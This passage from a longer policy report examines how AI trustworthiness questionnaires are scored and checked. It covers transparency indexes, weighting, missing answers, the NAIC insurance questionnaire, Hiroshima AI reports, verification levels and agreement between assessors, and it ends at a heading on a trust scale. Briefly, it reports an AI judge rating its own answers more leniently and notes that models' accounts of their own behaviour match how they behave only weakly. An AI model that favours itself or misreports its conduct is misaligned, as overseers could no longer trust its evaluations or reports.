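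Some companies did become more secretive. Wan and colleagues found that AI21 Labs disclosed the size of its training data in 2024 but not in 2025, and that OpenAI stopped naming the provider of its computing power. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 but not for Llama 4. These comparisons of the same company over time are better evidence of a decline in transparency than the 17-point drop, which mostly reflects which companies the researchers scored.

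### The AI Transparency Atlas

Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, also score what companies disclose, but they reject equal weights. Their software searches public documents for information on 36 topics. Three language models then label the information on each topic, by majority vote, as detailed, merely mentioned or absent. Scoring 50 AI models this way cost less than $3.

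Safety evaluation carries the largest weight, 25%, and covers topics such as deception and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). Critical risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and harm to children carry 20%. Basic model details and training data information carry 15% each, and four other sections share the rest.

Although safety has the largest weight, the results of red-teaming count for only 1% of the total, the same as the name of the organisation that developed the model. Evaluations of fairness and bias count for 3%, less than a description of the model's architecture.

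Mamirov and colleagues argue that unequal weights reveal dangerous gaps that an unweighted score would hide. As evidence, they report that the models together lost the most points on deception (148), followed by hallucinations (124) and child safety (116). But each of these topics is worth four points and red-teaming is worth only one, so 50 models could lose up to 200 points on each of these topics but at most 50 on red-teaming, even if nobody published any results. The ranking therefore partly reflects the weights the researchers chose. Comparing the share of available points lost is fairer, and the gaps are still large by that measure, at 74% for deception and 58% for child safety.

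The same company can score very differently in the Atlas and the Stanford index. xAI scores about 80% in the Atlas and 14 out of 100 in the index. The two sets of researchers looked at different versions of its Grok model, but they also weighted disclosures differently. Nearly half of the Atlas's points are for safety and critical risks. The Stanford index has 34 points for the resources that go into a model, such as data and computing power, and xAI earned at most three of them. Both scores measure "transparency", and a buyer who saw only one could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

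A company could also raise its Atlas score by writing more about the topics with the largest weights. The researchers acknowledge this, and say they use language models to check for substance as well as headings. That makes empty statements less useful, but a detailed account of a failed safety test can earn as many points as a detailed account of a successful one.

Some researchers prefer not to choose weights by hand. Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods*, propose combining ALTAI's requirements with PageRank, an algorithm that ranks web pages by the links they receive from other important pages. They represent the requirements and their components as a network and use the algorithm to calculate how trustworthy each part is. This makes the calculation consistent, but somebody still has to make subjective choices about what belongs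 in the network and which parts to link.

### What to do with "don't know"

Suppose a company answers ten questions about a product it has bought. It answers yes to four and no to two, and doesn't know the answers to the other four. If a yes is the good answer, there are two obvious ways to calculate its score:

- leaving out the unknown answers: 4 / (4 + 2) = 67%
- counting the unknown answers as no: 4 / 10 = 40%

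With a pass mark of 60%, the company passes under the first rule and fails under the second. If all four unknown answers turned out to be yes, its score would be 80%, so we know only that the true score is between 40% and 80%.

Each rule also encourages inaccurate answers. If unknown answers don't count, the company can change its two "no" answers to "don't know" and score 100%. If they count as "no", its staff have an incentive to guess "yes". The Norwegian company's staff would have had that incentive when answering questions about their bought-in recommender.

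Canadian departments have to choose the option with the lowest score when they don't know an answer. This is cautious for questions about safeguards, because the department gets no credit for a measure it can't confirm, but not for questions about risk, where the lowest score means the least risk. The project with a raw score of 54% has about 91 risk points. If its staff had not known about facts worth eight of those points, they would have recorded 83, or 49%, and the project would have dropped to Level II even with no safeguards.

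In the 2025 Stanford index, a company that lacks some information, such as how much energy its cloud provider used, can still earn the point if it says so and names the organisation it depends on for that information. This makes sense in a transparency index because the public learns something from the admission, but in a safety questionnaire the same rule could give credit for a test that nobody has run.

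Assessors also have to separate missing answers from questions that don't apply. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) grades the summaries of training data that EU law requires from developers of general-purpose AI. It scores each of 242 details as 1, 0.5 or 0 and multiplies the score by a weight. Missing information gets 0, but a question that doesn't apply is left out of the calculation, so a developer that used no synthetic data loses no points for omitting details about it. This is fair as long as someone checks that the question really doesn't apply, because a developer could otherwise avoid awkward questions by declaring them irrelevant.

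The most informative approach is to publish the range. A buyer who reads "between 40% and 80%, with four answers missing" knows to ask the supplier for them, whereas a buyer who sees only 67% or 40% can't tell that any are missing.

### Should there be a single total?

People making decisions often need a single number. A Canadian department must know which set of requirements applies to its project, and a buyer comparing forty products can't study a seven-axis chart for each one. Companies can also compete on total scores. Radclyffe and his co-authors cite credit ratings and car safety ratings as schemes that work because people can compare the results.

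When many items measure the same quality, adding them up gives a total that is more reliable than any single item, because some of the random mistakes in individual answers cancel out. But fairness, transparency, robustness and accountability are different qualities, and a system can be good at one and terrible at another. Adding their scores together may hide differences that a buyer needs to know about.

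A total can also look more precise than the answers justify. On the plain average, system A beat system B by 0.025. If each dimension's score came from ten yes-or-no items, changing one of A's answers from yes to no would lower A's score on that dimension by 0.1 and its average by 0.025. The two systems would then tie, and two assessors could easily disagree about one item.

Readers can check a total score only if they know exactly how the assessors calculated it. Blankvoort and colleagues explain that they average the scores of a summary's sections and convert the result into a letter grade. The eight transparency scores they publish for a model from the company Bria AI average 92.5%, but its overall transparency score is 87.0%, a B+, so some further step must have affected the total. The difference matters because another model's summary got an A with 92.9%.

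On balance, a total is useful for ranking systems that have met a minimum standard on every dimension. If the hospital required at least 0.5 on each, it would reject system A whatever its average, and could then compare B with other systems that passed. The minimum should depend on the use, so a film recommender could have a lower one for robustness. Publishing the separate scores, the weights and the number of unknown answers with the total would let buyers with other priorities calculate their own.

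Canadian officials and the Atlas both based their weights on judgments about which questions were most important. An insurer with enough records could set better weights by finding which answers were associated with later failures and giving those questions the most weight.

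## Who uses the scores, and can the answers be checked?

Some users of trustworthiness questionnaires never calculate a score. US insurance regulators read the answers to decide how closely to examine a company, and businesses can read a supplier's published answers before they buy. A wrong answer could lead an examiner to overlook a harmful system or a buyer to choose a worse product.

### The insurance commissioners' questionnaire

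Individual states regulate insurance in the United States, and their regulators work together through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). Insurers use AI to set prices, detect fraud and handle claims, and the regulators wanted a standard way of asking about it. Their questionnaire is now the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, although NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2026) also gives its former name, the AI Systems Evaluation Tool. The August 2026 draft, in NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026), has four parts:

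- In Exhibit A, the insurer counts the AI systems it uses in each area, such as marketing or claims, and the models that directly affect customers or could materially affect its finances.
- In Exhibit B, it describes how it governs AI, either in its own words or by completing a checklist.
- In Exhibit C, it gives details of its high-risk models, such as their limitations, the date of the last test and any action that regulators have taken over them.
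- In Exhibit D, it lists the data behind its models, from crime statistics to voice analysis, and names any outside supplier.

A regulator can start with Exhibit A and stop there if the insurer uses little AI. Otherwise, the answers help the regulator decide when to examine the insurer and how extensively. A worrying answer may bring more scrutiny, but insurers don't pass or fail.

Most of the items are about process. In Exhibit C, insurers discuss how they test a model for accuracy and unfair discrimination, but there is no separate field for an error rate, so an insurer could describe its tests without giving the results. The item on regulators' past actions is more revealing because it concerns something that may have gone wrong, and regulators can check the answer against their own records. It will still miss any harm that no regulator noticed.

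Insurers also decide which of their models are high-risk. If an insurer gives a "moderate" rating to a model that recommends refusing claims, it may never have to provide the details in Exhibit C. The August draft makes it harder to underrate a model by letting regulators request a list of the insurer's models with the inherent risk of each. Inherent risk is the risk before any safeguards, so an insurer can't justify a low rating by pointing to safeguards that nobody has checked.

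Under the original plan in NAIC's *AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot* (2026), ten states would try the questionnaire from January to September 2026. California and Louisiana also joined, making 12, and the states have worked together on the pilot since March. Some used the questionnaire in examinations they had already planned, while others sent it out separately. Each state could adapt the questions to local concerns, but this makes insurers in different states harder to compare.

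Hilton reported in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* that trade groups heavily criticised the project. The American Council of Life Insurers (ACLI), whose 275 members hold 93% of the industry's US assets, asked for a voluntary pilot without penalties, stronger confidentiality and fewer duplicate requests from different states in its letter *AI Systems Evaluation Tool 2.0* (2025). It also asked regulators to delete Exhibit D, which it considered too burdensome.

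The regulators kept Exhibit D, but they may accept answers that an insurer has already given to another state. They did not adopt another ACLI proposal, to leave algorithms that don't make autonomous decisions out of Exhibit A. This would have excluded a model that advises an employee to refuse a claim, even if the employee almost always follows its advice. The August draft counts models that advise people as well as models that decide alone.

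By August, the regulators had reported results about the form but none about the insurers. They had clarified its definitions, added questions about explaining models and overseeing suppliers, and asked insurers to give a document name and page number for their checklist answers. They planned to consider a final version at their autumn meeting. The regulators ran the pilot to find out whether the questionnaire helps insurers explain their governance and helps regulators understand it. Testing whether insurers with better answers treat fewer customers unfairly was not one of the pilot's aims, and would probably take longer than nine months.

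### What buyers can learn from the Hiroshima reports

A company choosing an AI supplier may be able to read the supplier's report under the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP), which the G7 countries started in 2023. The OECD launched the reporting framework in February 2025. Organisations answer 39 questions on topics such as risk, security and governance, and the OECD publishes their answers. The first round produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. For the OECD's *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, researchers interviewed 11 of the first 19 participants and found that some use their reports to inform business customers.

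The OECD analysed 20 of the reports in 2025 and concluded in its announcement (OECD, 2025) that leading developers are taking "significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure, and that many have increasingly sophisticated ways of evaluating risks. However, the evidence is the developers' own account. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff check that the organisation is eligible, every question is answered and the links work, but they do not verify the substance of the answers. The analysis therefore reliably describes what developers say they do, but it is weak evidence of how robust their systems are.

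In *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (2026), Bogen, Kerry and colleagues read 24 reports and found that companies described their red-teaming but rarely gave error rates or benchmark results. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen covered company-wide practices, ten combined these with information about particular models, and only one focused on models. A buyer may read a long report and still not know whether a particular product is reliable.

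The OECD displays participants' names and logos. A buyer could mistake this for approval, although the OECD's rules say that a listing is neither an endorsement nor a certification. The OECD can remove an organisation that gave inaccurate information or acted inconsistently with its report. But its staff don't verify the answers, so they would probably depend on a customer, a journalist or a former employee to tell them about such problems.

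A score would make the reports easier to compare, but several participants strongly objected when researchers presented a draft scoring system in Tokyo in June 2025. They feared that rankings would discourage companies from taking part and lead them to write the reports for show. Both risks are real, but without a common measure, buyers have to read the reports to compare them.

The second version of the framework, which the OECD (2026) launched in May, should help a little. It has separate questions for organisations that develop models, build applications or deploy them, and more than 50 organisations have pledged to complete it. Buyers can also ask for more than the public report. OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI* notes that firms selling to other businesses often share information about their systems privately with clients. The best time to ask for test results is before signing the contract,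 because the supplier still wants the sale.

### What an insurer would want to know

An insurer that covers businesses against AI failures has a more direct interest in the answers, because it pays when a system fails. It can use them to decide whether to offer cover, what to charge and what to exclude, as cyber insurers do with answers about backups and passwords.

AM Best, which rates insurers, has a similar problem because it must judge a company's controls from outside. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best told the commissioners in August that two companies can have the same AI policy but govern their systems very differently. He would want to see what a company did when its monitoring found a problem, and an example of a person challenging or changing the AI's result, or stopping the process. He said a monitoring dashboard is weak evidence if it never leads to change. AM Best has no formal process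 for collecting this information, and his talk did not change its rating criteria.

His examples suggest that "When did a reviewer last overrule the AI, and why?" is a better question for an insurance application than "Does a person review the AI's decisions?" Almost any business can say that a person reviews the decisions, but an example of an overruled decision is harder to invent. A business with no example may have an excellent system, or its reviewers may approve everything, so the insurer would also have to ask how many decisions the reviewers had checked.

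### How honest people give wrong answers

The person filling in the form often doesn't have the information, as with the Norwegian company's recommender. Bogen and colleagues found that small application providers and advisory firms also know little about the companies that supply them. Buyers can ask for a contract that gives them the right to test the product or to be told about important updates, but Imsirovic warned that these rights can be much harder to obtain than internal controls.

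Vague questions cause errors even when the respondent has every document. ACLI complained that an early draft of the commissioners' questionnaire used the terms "AI Systems", "AI models" and "AI System models" but defined only the first. Suppose two insurers use the same claims software, which contains four models. One might count it as one system and the other as four, so the second would appear to rely much more heavily on AI. The August draft defines both systems and models and has separate columns for them.

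The Hiroshima questions often took the form "Does your organization do X?", and companies tended to answer in equally general terms. On privacy, they said they had policies but gave little detail about how they prevent personal information in training data from leaking. Most also described their governance without clearly separating what they already did from what they were planning or trying out. Even when a company answered in good faith, a reader could easily assume that a planned procedure was already in use.

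A "yes" may also refer to a policy that nobody follows. Imsirovic said that the most consistent answer he gets to questions about governance is that there is "a human in the loop". Suppose an insurer has one employee check 400 AI summaries of claims in an eight-hour day. That leaves 72 seconds for each, which may not be enough time to open the original file. The insurer can truthfully say that a person checks every summary, but many mistakes will get through.

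Answers also go out of date. Imsirovic described companies that try out a tool, find that it works and let more people use it, without redesigning the process around it. He also cited a review of more than 177,000 tools for AI agents by the UK AI Security Institute and the Bank of England. Tools that change an outside system, rather than just reading from it, rose from about a quarter of usage to 65% in 16 months. A company that accurately described its agents as research assistants at the start of that period could have had agents making payments by the end.

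### When a contract depends on the answer

If a "yes" helps a company win a contract or keep a licence, the company has a reason to do the work that would make the answer true. Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments and large buyers should count meaningful Hiroshima reports in a supplier's favour. This could give companies a stronger reason to take part. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force that helped develop the framework submitted a report.

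The same reward also encourages exaggeration. Suppose a supplier thinks that a false "yes" would raise its chance of winning a contract from 30% to 50%, and that the contract would bring in $200,000 of profit. On average, the false answer is worth:

(0.5 − 0.3) × $200,000 = $40,000

If lying would gain a supplier $40,000 and discovery would cost it $300,000 in penalties and lost business, lying is profitable on average as long as the chance of discovery is below 40,000 / 300,000, or about 13%. A buyer who only reads the forms will rarely discover a lie. Thoroughly checking one bidder in five, chosen at random, makes lying unprofitable on average for all of them, provided that the checks reliably expose false answers.

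Fear of discovery can also make companies say less, especially if they expect an honest "no" to hurt them. This is partly why ACLI wanted a pilot without penalties. *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026) reported that in November 2026 White House officials also urged the government to ease liability so that companies would disclose more about AI. Leniency makes sense for a company that admits a weakness and fixes it. If it also protected companies that give false answers, it would encourage more disclosure but make the disclosures less reliable.

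### Five levels of checking

Suppose an insurer says that a person reviews every claim its AI recommends refusing. A regulator could check this at five levels. The costs below are rough estimates, because they depend on the system and on how much the company cooperates.

| Level | What the regulator does | What this can catch | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported answer | Reads the "yes" | Blanks and contradictions | Minutes |
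| Attached document | Reads the review policy | A missing, outdated or irrelevant policy | Hours |
| Interview | Asks reviewers about the last refusal they overturned | A policy that staff don't know or don't follow | Days, including the staff's time |
| Outside testing | Adds claims with known errors and counts how many the reviewers notice | Reviews that take place but don't work | Weeks of expert work, and access to the system |
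| Continuous access | Follows the records for months | Reviews that get worse after an update or staff cuts | Permanent staff, and strict security |

Most Hiroshima reports belong at the first level, although some include links to documents and a few organisations say they use outside audits. Bogen and colleagues recommend that companies state which parts of a report someone has independently audited, who did it, when, and what they found. This would take little extra work where an audit already exists, and readers would know which answers to treat with more caution.

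The commissioners' checklist reaches the second level because it includes page references. Regulators who use it during an examination can go further by interviewing staff or requesting test results, so a "yes" is better evidence in a state that does this than in one that only sends out the form.

Imsirovic learns most of what he knows about insurers' governance from conversation and has seen little documentation of it. An interview adds a great deal to the form if the interviewer asks for a recent example and the record of it, but almost nothing if the interviewer accepts "a human in the loop" as an answer.

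Outside testing can find problems that the staff don't know about. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) tested a framework for outside assessors on a public agency's resource allocation tool and interviewed six experts about it. They report early evidence that the framework can identify problems specific to a system. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many problems the assessors missed or whether the agency's tool worked better afterwards.

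A test result may also stop being accurate when conditions change. Imsirovic cited an experiment in which the UK AI Security Institute gave AI models ten times the computing budget for simulated cyberattacks, and their performance improved by 59% without any retraining. A company could therefore pass a test and then create a new risk, without changing the model, by giving it more time, better tools or wider permissions.

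Continuous access makes it easier to notice such changes, and a few AI developers now allow something close to it. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given employee-like access to six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. These assessors work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

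These arrangements let outsiders check claims that a questionnaire leaves the company to check itself. They are costly, and the developer still influences what the assessors examine and what the public reads. A problem outside the agreed scope could stay hidden as long as it would have without them. An insurer that builds a claims tool on one of these developers' models can't assume that the assessors have examined that tool.

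Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. It is too early to say which level these audits will reach. Auditors who only read policies would work at the second level, and those who run their own tests would reach the fourth. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies have to choose their auditors before they know what those standards are.

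### The case for unchecked answers

Testing every AI system from outside would be impractical. A buyer who spent two weeks testing each of 40 suppliers' products would need 80 weeks, and many of the products would have changed by then. One person could read 40 completed questionnaires in a few days. Small firms that couldn't afford an auditor can still complete a form. Three of the 24 organisations whose reports Bogen and colleagues read had fewer than ten employees.

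Filling in the form can be useful even if nobody outside the company reads it. For example, a team may discover that nobody is responsible for handling complaints and appoint someone. Many Hiroshima participants told interviewers that preparing the report, which meant coordinating departments and clarifying who was responsible for what, was as valuable as publishing it. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Reporting Framework* also mentions benefits for coordination and for building staff's abilities.

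The evidence for these benefits comes from organisations that chose to take part and may have had the most to gain. It consists of their accounts of the process, not a count of the problems they fixed. Of the 24 organisations, 18 had at least 250 employees, and Bogen and colleagues warn that smaller ones may lack the time and knowledge to take part. The simpler second version may make it easier for them.

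Still, a team can benefit from discussing the questions even if no one else relies on its answers. A small firm could complete the whole questionnaire privately, when it has little reason to exaggerate, and use the answers to decide what to fix. If a customer's contract then depends on three of those answers, the customer can ask for evidence for those three.

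## Do different assessors give the same system the same score?

Two honest assessors can give the same AI system very different scores, even when they use the same questionnaire. The clearest example is a September 2026 study by Tokas and colleagues at the research institute SINTEF. It compared four ALTAI assessments of the recommender that the Norwegian company bought for its second-hand marketplace. Other researchers have found much closer agreement, mostly when assessors looked for specific facts in the same documents.

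### Four assessments of one recommender

The three SINTEF researchers, whose expertise covered human–computer interaction, machine learning and data protection, assessed the recommender separately. Two of the company's senior employees, one in management and one in a technical role, completed a fourth assessment together.

The researchers first tried to make sure that they understood the questions in the same way. They read through ALTAI together, and then each did a trial assessment of one of the seven requirements, human agency and oversight. They noted unclear questions and missing information, discussed their notes, and only then completed the whole questionnaire independently. Their scores still differed widely:

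| Requirement | Analyst 1 | Analyst 2 | Analyst 3 | Company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 0 | about 3 | about 3 | about 4 |
| Fairness | 0 | about 3 | below 1 | 1 to 1.5 |
| Accountability | low to middling | about 3 | about 3 | 1 to 1.5 |
| Social and environmental well-being | low to middling | about 3 | 3.5 to 4 | 1 to 1.5 |
| Robustness and safety | low to middling | about 1.5 | low | 1 to 1.5 |

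Rajamäki, Gioulekas and colleagues (2023) report in *ALTAI Tool for Assessing AI-Based Technologies* that organisations using the tool rate themselves from 0 ("non-existing") to 4 ("fully adequate"). If the chart uses the same scale, the four transparency scores range from the lowest possible score to the highest. Tokas and colleagues don't state the chart's maximum, and they call scores of about 3 "mid-range", which would fit a slightly longer scale, but the gap between the transparency scores would be large on either scale.

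If a buyer required a fairness score of at least 2, the recommender would pass under Analyst 2's assessment and fail under the other three.

Analyst 2 gave higher scores than the company did for fairness, accountability and well-being, so the company didn't simply inflate its own scores. But it gave itself about 4 for transparency, even though its senior staff couldn't answer several questions about how the product worked. The staff may have been thinking of what the company tells its customers, while Analyst 1 may have been thinking of the missing documents about the model.

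All four assessments gave robustness a fairly low score, the closest agreement in the study. This is weak evidence that the recommender is fragile, because the researchers had no performance evaluations or security test results. They may have agreed mainly because they all lacked evidence of robustness.

### Why the scores differed

The ALTAI tool has no "don't know" option, so the researchers had to guess when they lacked information. If two assessors can't find out whether the supplier tested the recommender for bias, one might answer yes because a reputable supplier probably would have, and the other might answer no because there is no evidence of a test. Both approaches are defensible, but over dozens of questions, the choice between them would have a large effect on the score.

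Tokas and colleagues attribute the variation to differences in information and in values. Better documents can reduce the first but can't settle disagreements about values. For example, two assessors might know exactly how the recommender treats older shoppers and still disagree about whether that treatment is fair. The researchers suggest that assessors write down such judgements so others can see them. They expect values to matter most for fairness and social well-being, and least for robustness, where people can in principle check the answers by testing.

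Unclear questions probably added to the variation. A question about a "stop button" makes sense for a robot, but for an online shop, one assessor might take it to mean switching off the recommendations and another might consider it irrelevant. The tool also made it hard to mark a question as irrelevant.

The study can't show how much each of these causes contributed. A better test would give every assessor the same complete documents. Any remaining differences would then come mostly from the questions' wording or the assessors' values, and the assessors could explain how they understood each disputed question.

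The evidence is also limited to four assessments of one product. The researchers didn't ask for the supplier's private documents, because they wanted to reproduce the conditions buyers usually face. Their results show that scores for a bought-in product can vary widely, but not how often this happens or how much a developer's own staff would disagree about a system they had built. Tokas and colleagues describe the agreement between assessors as low, but didn't calculate a measure of it.

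### Working out kappa

One such measure, Cohen's kappa, depends on how often each assessor says yes as well as on how often they agree. Suppose two people each answer 50 yes-or-no items about a system:

| | Second says yes | Second says no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First says yes** | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| **First says no** | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| **Total** | 25 | 25 | 50 |

They agree on 35 of the 50 items, or 70%. The first assessor says yes to 60% of the items and the second to 50%, so the agreement to expect by chance is:

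(0.6 × 0.5) + (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5

That gives:

kappa = (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4

The assessors therefore achieved 40% of the possible improvement on chance, which is much less impressive than 70% agreement sounds.

Comparing total scores can hide even more disagreement. Suppose the second assessor had said yes to ten of the items that the first rejected, instead of five. Both would then have said yes to 30 items and scored the system 60%. But they would have disagreed on 20 of the 50 items, and kappa would be only 0.17. A company that received both scores would still not know which problems to fix.

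Kappa can also make agreement look worse than it is. Suppose two assessors answer 50 items. Both say yes to 46, and each says yes to two more that the other rejects, so they agree on 92% of the items. But two people who say yes that often would agree on slightly more than 92% by chance, so kappa is just below zero.

In *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (2026), five experts checked the output of a tool that applies the EU's AI Act to particular systems. When they judged whether facts the tool had proposed were right, 62 of their 72 answers were yes. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure like kappa that works for any number of assessors, was −0.03. The experts mostly gave the same answer, but there were too few "no" answers to show whether they would spot the same errors. Self-assessments in which companies say yes to nearly everything would have the same problem, so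 researchers should report the raw agreement and the share of yes answers alongside kappa.

### When assessors agree more

Assessors agreed fairly well when scoring AI companies for the Stanford transparency index. In the 2023 edition, the two researchers scoring each company agreed on 85.2% of the indicators, with a kappa of 0.67, according to Stanford CRFM. Wan and colleagues report that agreement rose to 89.4% in 2025.

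That still left 138 disagreements, or about 11 for each company. Some would have cancelled out in the total, but a company's score could have differed by several points if one researcher had worked alone. The companies then clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on an average of 18.9 indicators. Two researchers can agree that a company has not disclosed something because both missed it or the company has not yet told them.

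*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) found similar agreement on a scale with more than two levels. Its volunteers graded reports on how AI models had been evaluated, and two volunteers independently made each of 390 judgements. They gave the same grade in 85.4% of cases and were within one point in 96.2%. Alpha was 0.75 for reports issued when a model was released and 0.83 for later ones.

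Assessors agree less when they have to decide whether a document proves that something happens in practice. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors rated the strength of security controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same score in 18 of 30 cases and were within one point in 29. They disagreed mostly about controls that the documents described but that left no separate evidence to inspect. For example, if a project's documents describe a scan for security flaws but nothing in the software forces developers to run it, one assessor might give credit for the description while another might want evidence of the scan itself.

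The same 30 pairs of scores produced a kappa of 0.58 or 0.73, depending on how heavily the calculation penalised large disagreements compared with small ones. Kappas from two studies are therefore comparable only if the researchers calculated them in the same way.

Experts can also disagree about legal categories. The five experts who checked the AI Act tool all considered a hiring system "high risk". For a second system, three chose high risk, one thought the law prohibited it and one couldn't tell. Two of them commented that the documents alone didn't support the rule the tool had used to classify the system. The difference between "high risk" and "prohibited" determines whether a company may sell the system.

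Assessors may agree more on rankings than on scores. In *Best Practices and Scoring System on Reviewing A.I. based Medical Imaging Papers* (2022), five reviewers applied one checklist to three papers about medical AI. Four ranked the papers in the same order, and the fifth swapped the top two, which that reviewer had scored only two points apart. This is encouraging for buyers who only need to choose the best of several products, but there were only three papers and the reviewers had helped write the checklist.

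### Replacing people with AI judges

Using an AI model as the assessor makes scoring cheaper and more consistent, but its scores can still differ from those of other methods. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compared ways of scoring 2,160 attempts by AI agents to complete tasks. When an AI judge scored the same attempt twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. But its verdicts matched the benchmark's own scoring in only 49% to 68% of cases, depending on the task and the agent. A company that tested its judge only by running it twice would miss this disagreement.

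Changing the judge can also change the ranking. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) had four AI models judge their own and one another's answers to medical questions with missing information. Kappa was 0.65, almost as high as in the first Stanford index. But GPT-5.5 rated 86% of its own answers appropriate, while Gemini 3.5 Flash rated only 64% of them appropriate. GPT-5.5 came second of the four models on its own ratings and last on Gemini's. GPT-5.5 was also the most lenient judge overall, so favouritism towards its own answers can't explain the whole gap.

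### Easier questions to agree on

One way to improve agreement is to replace questions that need judgement with questions of fact. ETAPAS, an EU-funded project for public authorities, did this in its questionnaire because its team considered many self-assessment questions "not very objective and generalisable". One item is whether the organisation has adopted a code of conduct for new technology and shared it with all employees. Two assessors with access to the same records should usually agree on the answer.

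But this is a process question, like many of ALTAI's, so the answer wouldn't show how the system behaves. Some of the project's factual questions also require a judgement. For instance, assessors must say whether the organisation has ways to measure whether a system makes an "unacceptable" number of inaccurate predictions, and they may disagree about what is unacceptable.

Questions about measured results can avoid both problems. If a questionnaire specifies the test data, the groups and the calculation, two assessors should get the same error rate for each group, and the answer describes what the system does. People would still have to agree on which groups to compare and how large a difference to allow, but they could do that before seeing the results.

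### What "reliable" meant in the SHAPES pilots

The SINTEF results seem to conflict with an earlier study of ALTAI in healthcare. That study covered three of the seven pilots in SHAPES, a European project that tested technology for older people. One pilot used a smart mirror and sensors that detect falls, another guided physical rehabilitation at home, and the third monitored people's health remotely. Rajamäki and colleagues report that the project's partners considered ALTAI "reliable and easy-to-use".

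One leader completed the questionnaire for each pilot, and each pilot used different technology, so there were no independent assessments of the same system to compare. The partners' comment is evidence that they were satisfied with the tool. They don't appear to have meant that different assessors would reach the same score, so the comment doesn't contradict the SINTEF study.

Some of their experiences also suggest that different people might have answered differently. A few assessors asked the researchers to clarify questions, and participants had trouble interpreting the scores. Rajamäki and colleagues found the tool's recommendations long, repetitive and hard to use, and wrote a simpler list. They also thought an independent assessor could offer valuable insights.

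Their account doesn't even make clear whether a high score is good or bad. They describe transparency as the best result and robustness as the worst, but they also state that a high score on the chart corresponds to a high number of recommendations, which would make a high score a bad sign. Robustness received only five recommendations across the three pilots, while fairness received 43. Tokas and colleagues treat a high score as good, so a reader who relied on both studies could interpret the same chart in opposite ways.

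A more cautious follow-up paper, *From Trustworthy AI to Superintelligence Governance* (August 2026), reports that results in the pilots depended heavily on the assessing team's expertise, awareness of risk and incentives, and that this makes systems hard to compare. This fits the SINTEF results, but the paper gives the project's later view of its experience and contains no new data. The pilots also had no second set of scores to show how large the effect was.

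### Lessons from company ratings

Agencies that rate companies' environmental conduct, social conduct and management for investors also disagree with each other. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, compared the ratings of six agencies and found an average correlation of 0.54, where 1 would mean that the ratings rose and fell together perfectly. Investors could therefore see the same company as responsible or mediocre, depending on which agency they used.

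The researchers traced 56% of the divergence to agencies measuring the same quality differently. For example, one agency might judge a company's treatment of workers by staff turnover and another by the number of lawsuits. Another 38% came from agencies covering different topics, and 6% from agencies weighting the topics differently.

This suggests that a common list of topics and weights would not be enough to make AI scores agree. The SINTEF assessors all used the same tool, with the same topics and weights, and their transparency scores still ranged from 0 to about 4. The tool chooses some questions based on earlier answers, so the assessors may not all have seen exactly the same ones, but most of the variation must have come from how they answered.

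### Does disagreement make the exercise more useful?

People who use ALTAI could reply that disagreement is useful because it starts a discussion, and Tokas and colleagues recommend using the charts this way. If one assessor gives transparency 0 and another gives it 4, they may discover that one has a document the other needs, or that they disagree about what customers ought to know. The High-Level Expert Group on AI also designed the list to encourage "thoughtful reflection", and lets organisations leave out questions or add their own.

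This is a good reason to do the exercise, but not to trust the score. Customers who see only a 4 for transparency can't take part in the discussion, and don't know that another assessor would have given a 0. A score that depends so much on who filled in the form is unlikely to predict failures well. If organisations choose different questions, their scores aren't comparable even when their assessors agree.

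The discussion may not help everyone who takes part. The Norwegian company wanted to know about its product and called the analysis "very little useful" for evaluating the recommender's quality and functions, although it considered the questions thorough. The researchers found the process more valuable, but they were studying the questionnaire.

Teams can also lose the benefit of disagreement by settling on one answer too early. In *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*, Borg, Bronson and colleagues (2021) used ALTAI to assess software that brakes a car when it detects a pedestrian. Two of the eight authors drafted the assessment, two more refined it with them, and the other four reviewed it from an industrial perspective. This brought in expertise from ethics, engineering and testing, and probably produced a better assessment than one person would have written. But the reviewers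 started from a draft, so the final version can't show how much eight independent assessments would have differed.

Assessors would do better to answer separately first, compare their answers, and then publish the range of their original scores along with the agreed score. If that takes too long for the whole questionnaire, a second person could answer a random sample of the items from the same documents, without seeing the first person's answers. If the two disagreed on six of 20 items, the organisation would have good reason to check the rest before showing anyone the total.

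## What do answers from users, or from the AI itself, tell us?

Expert assessors are slow and expensive, and they often disagree. A company could quickly collect thousands of answers from its system's users or from an AI model. But users' answers describe how much they trust the system, and models' answers about their own behaviour have so far corresponded only weakly to how they behave. Models have done better at grading documents about other systems.

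### The Trust in Automation Scale

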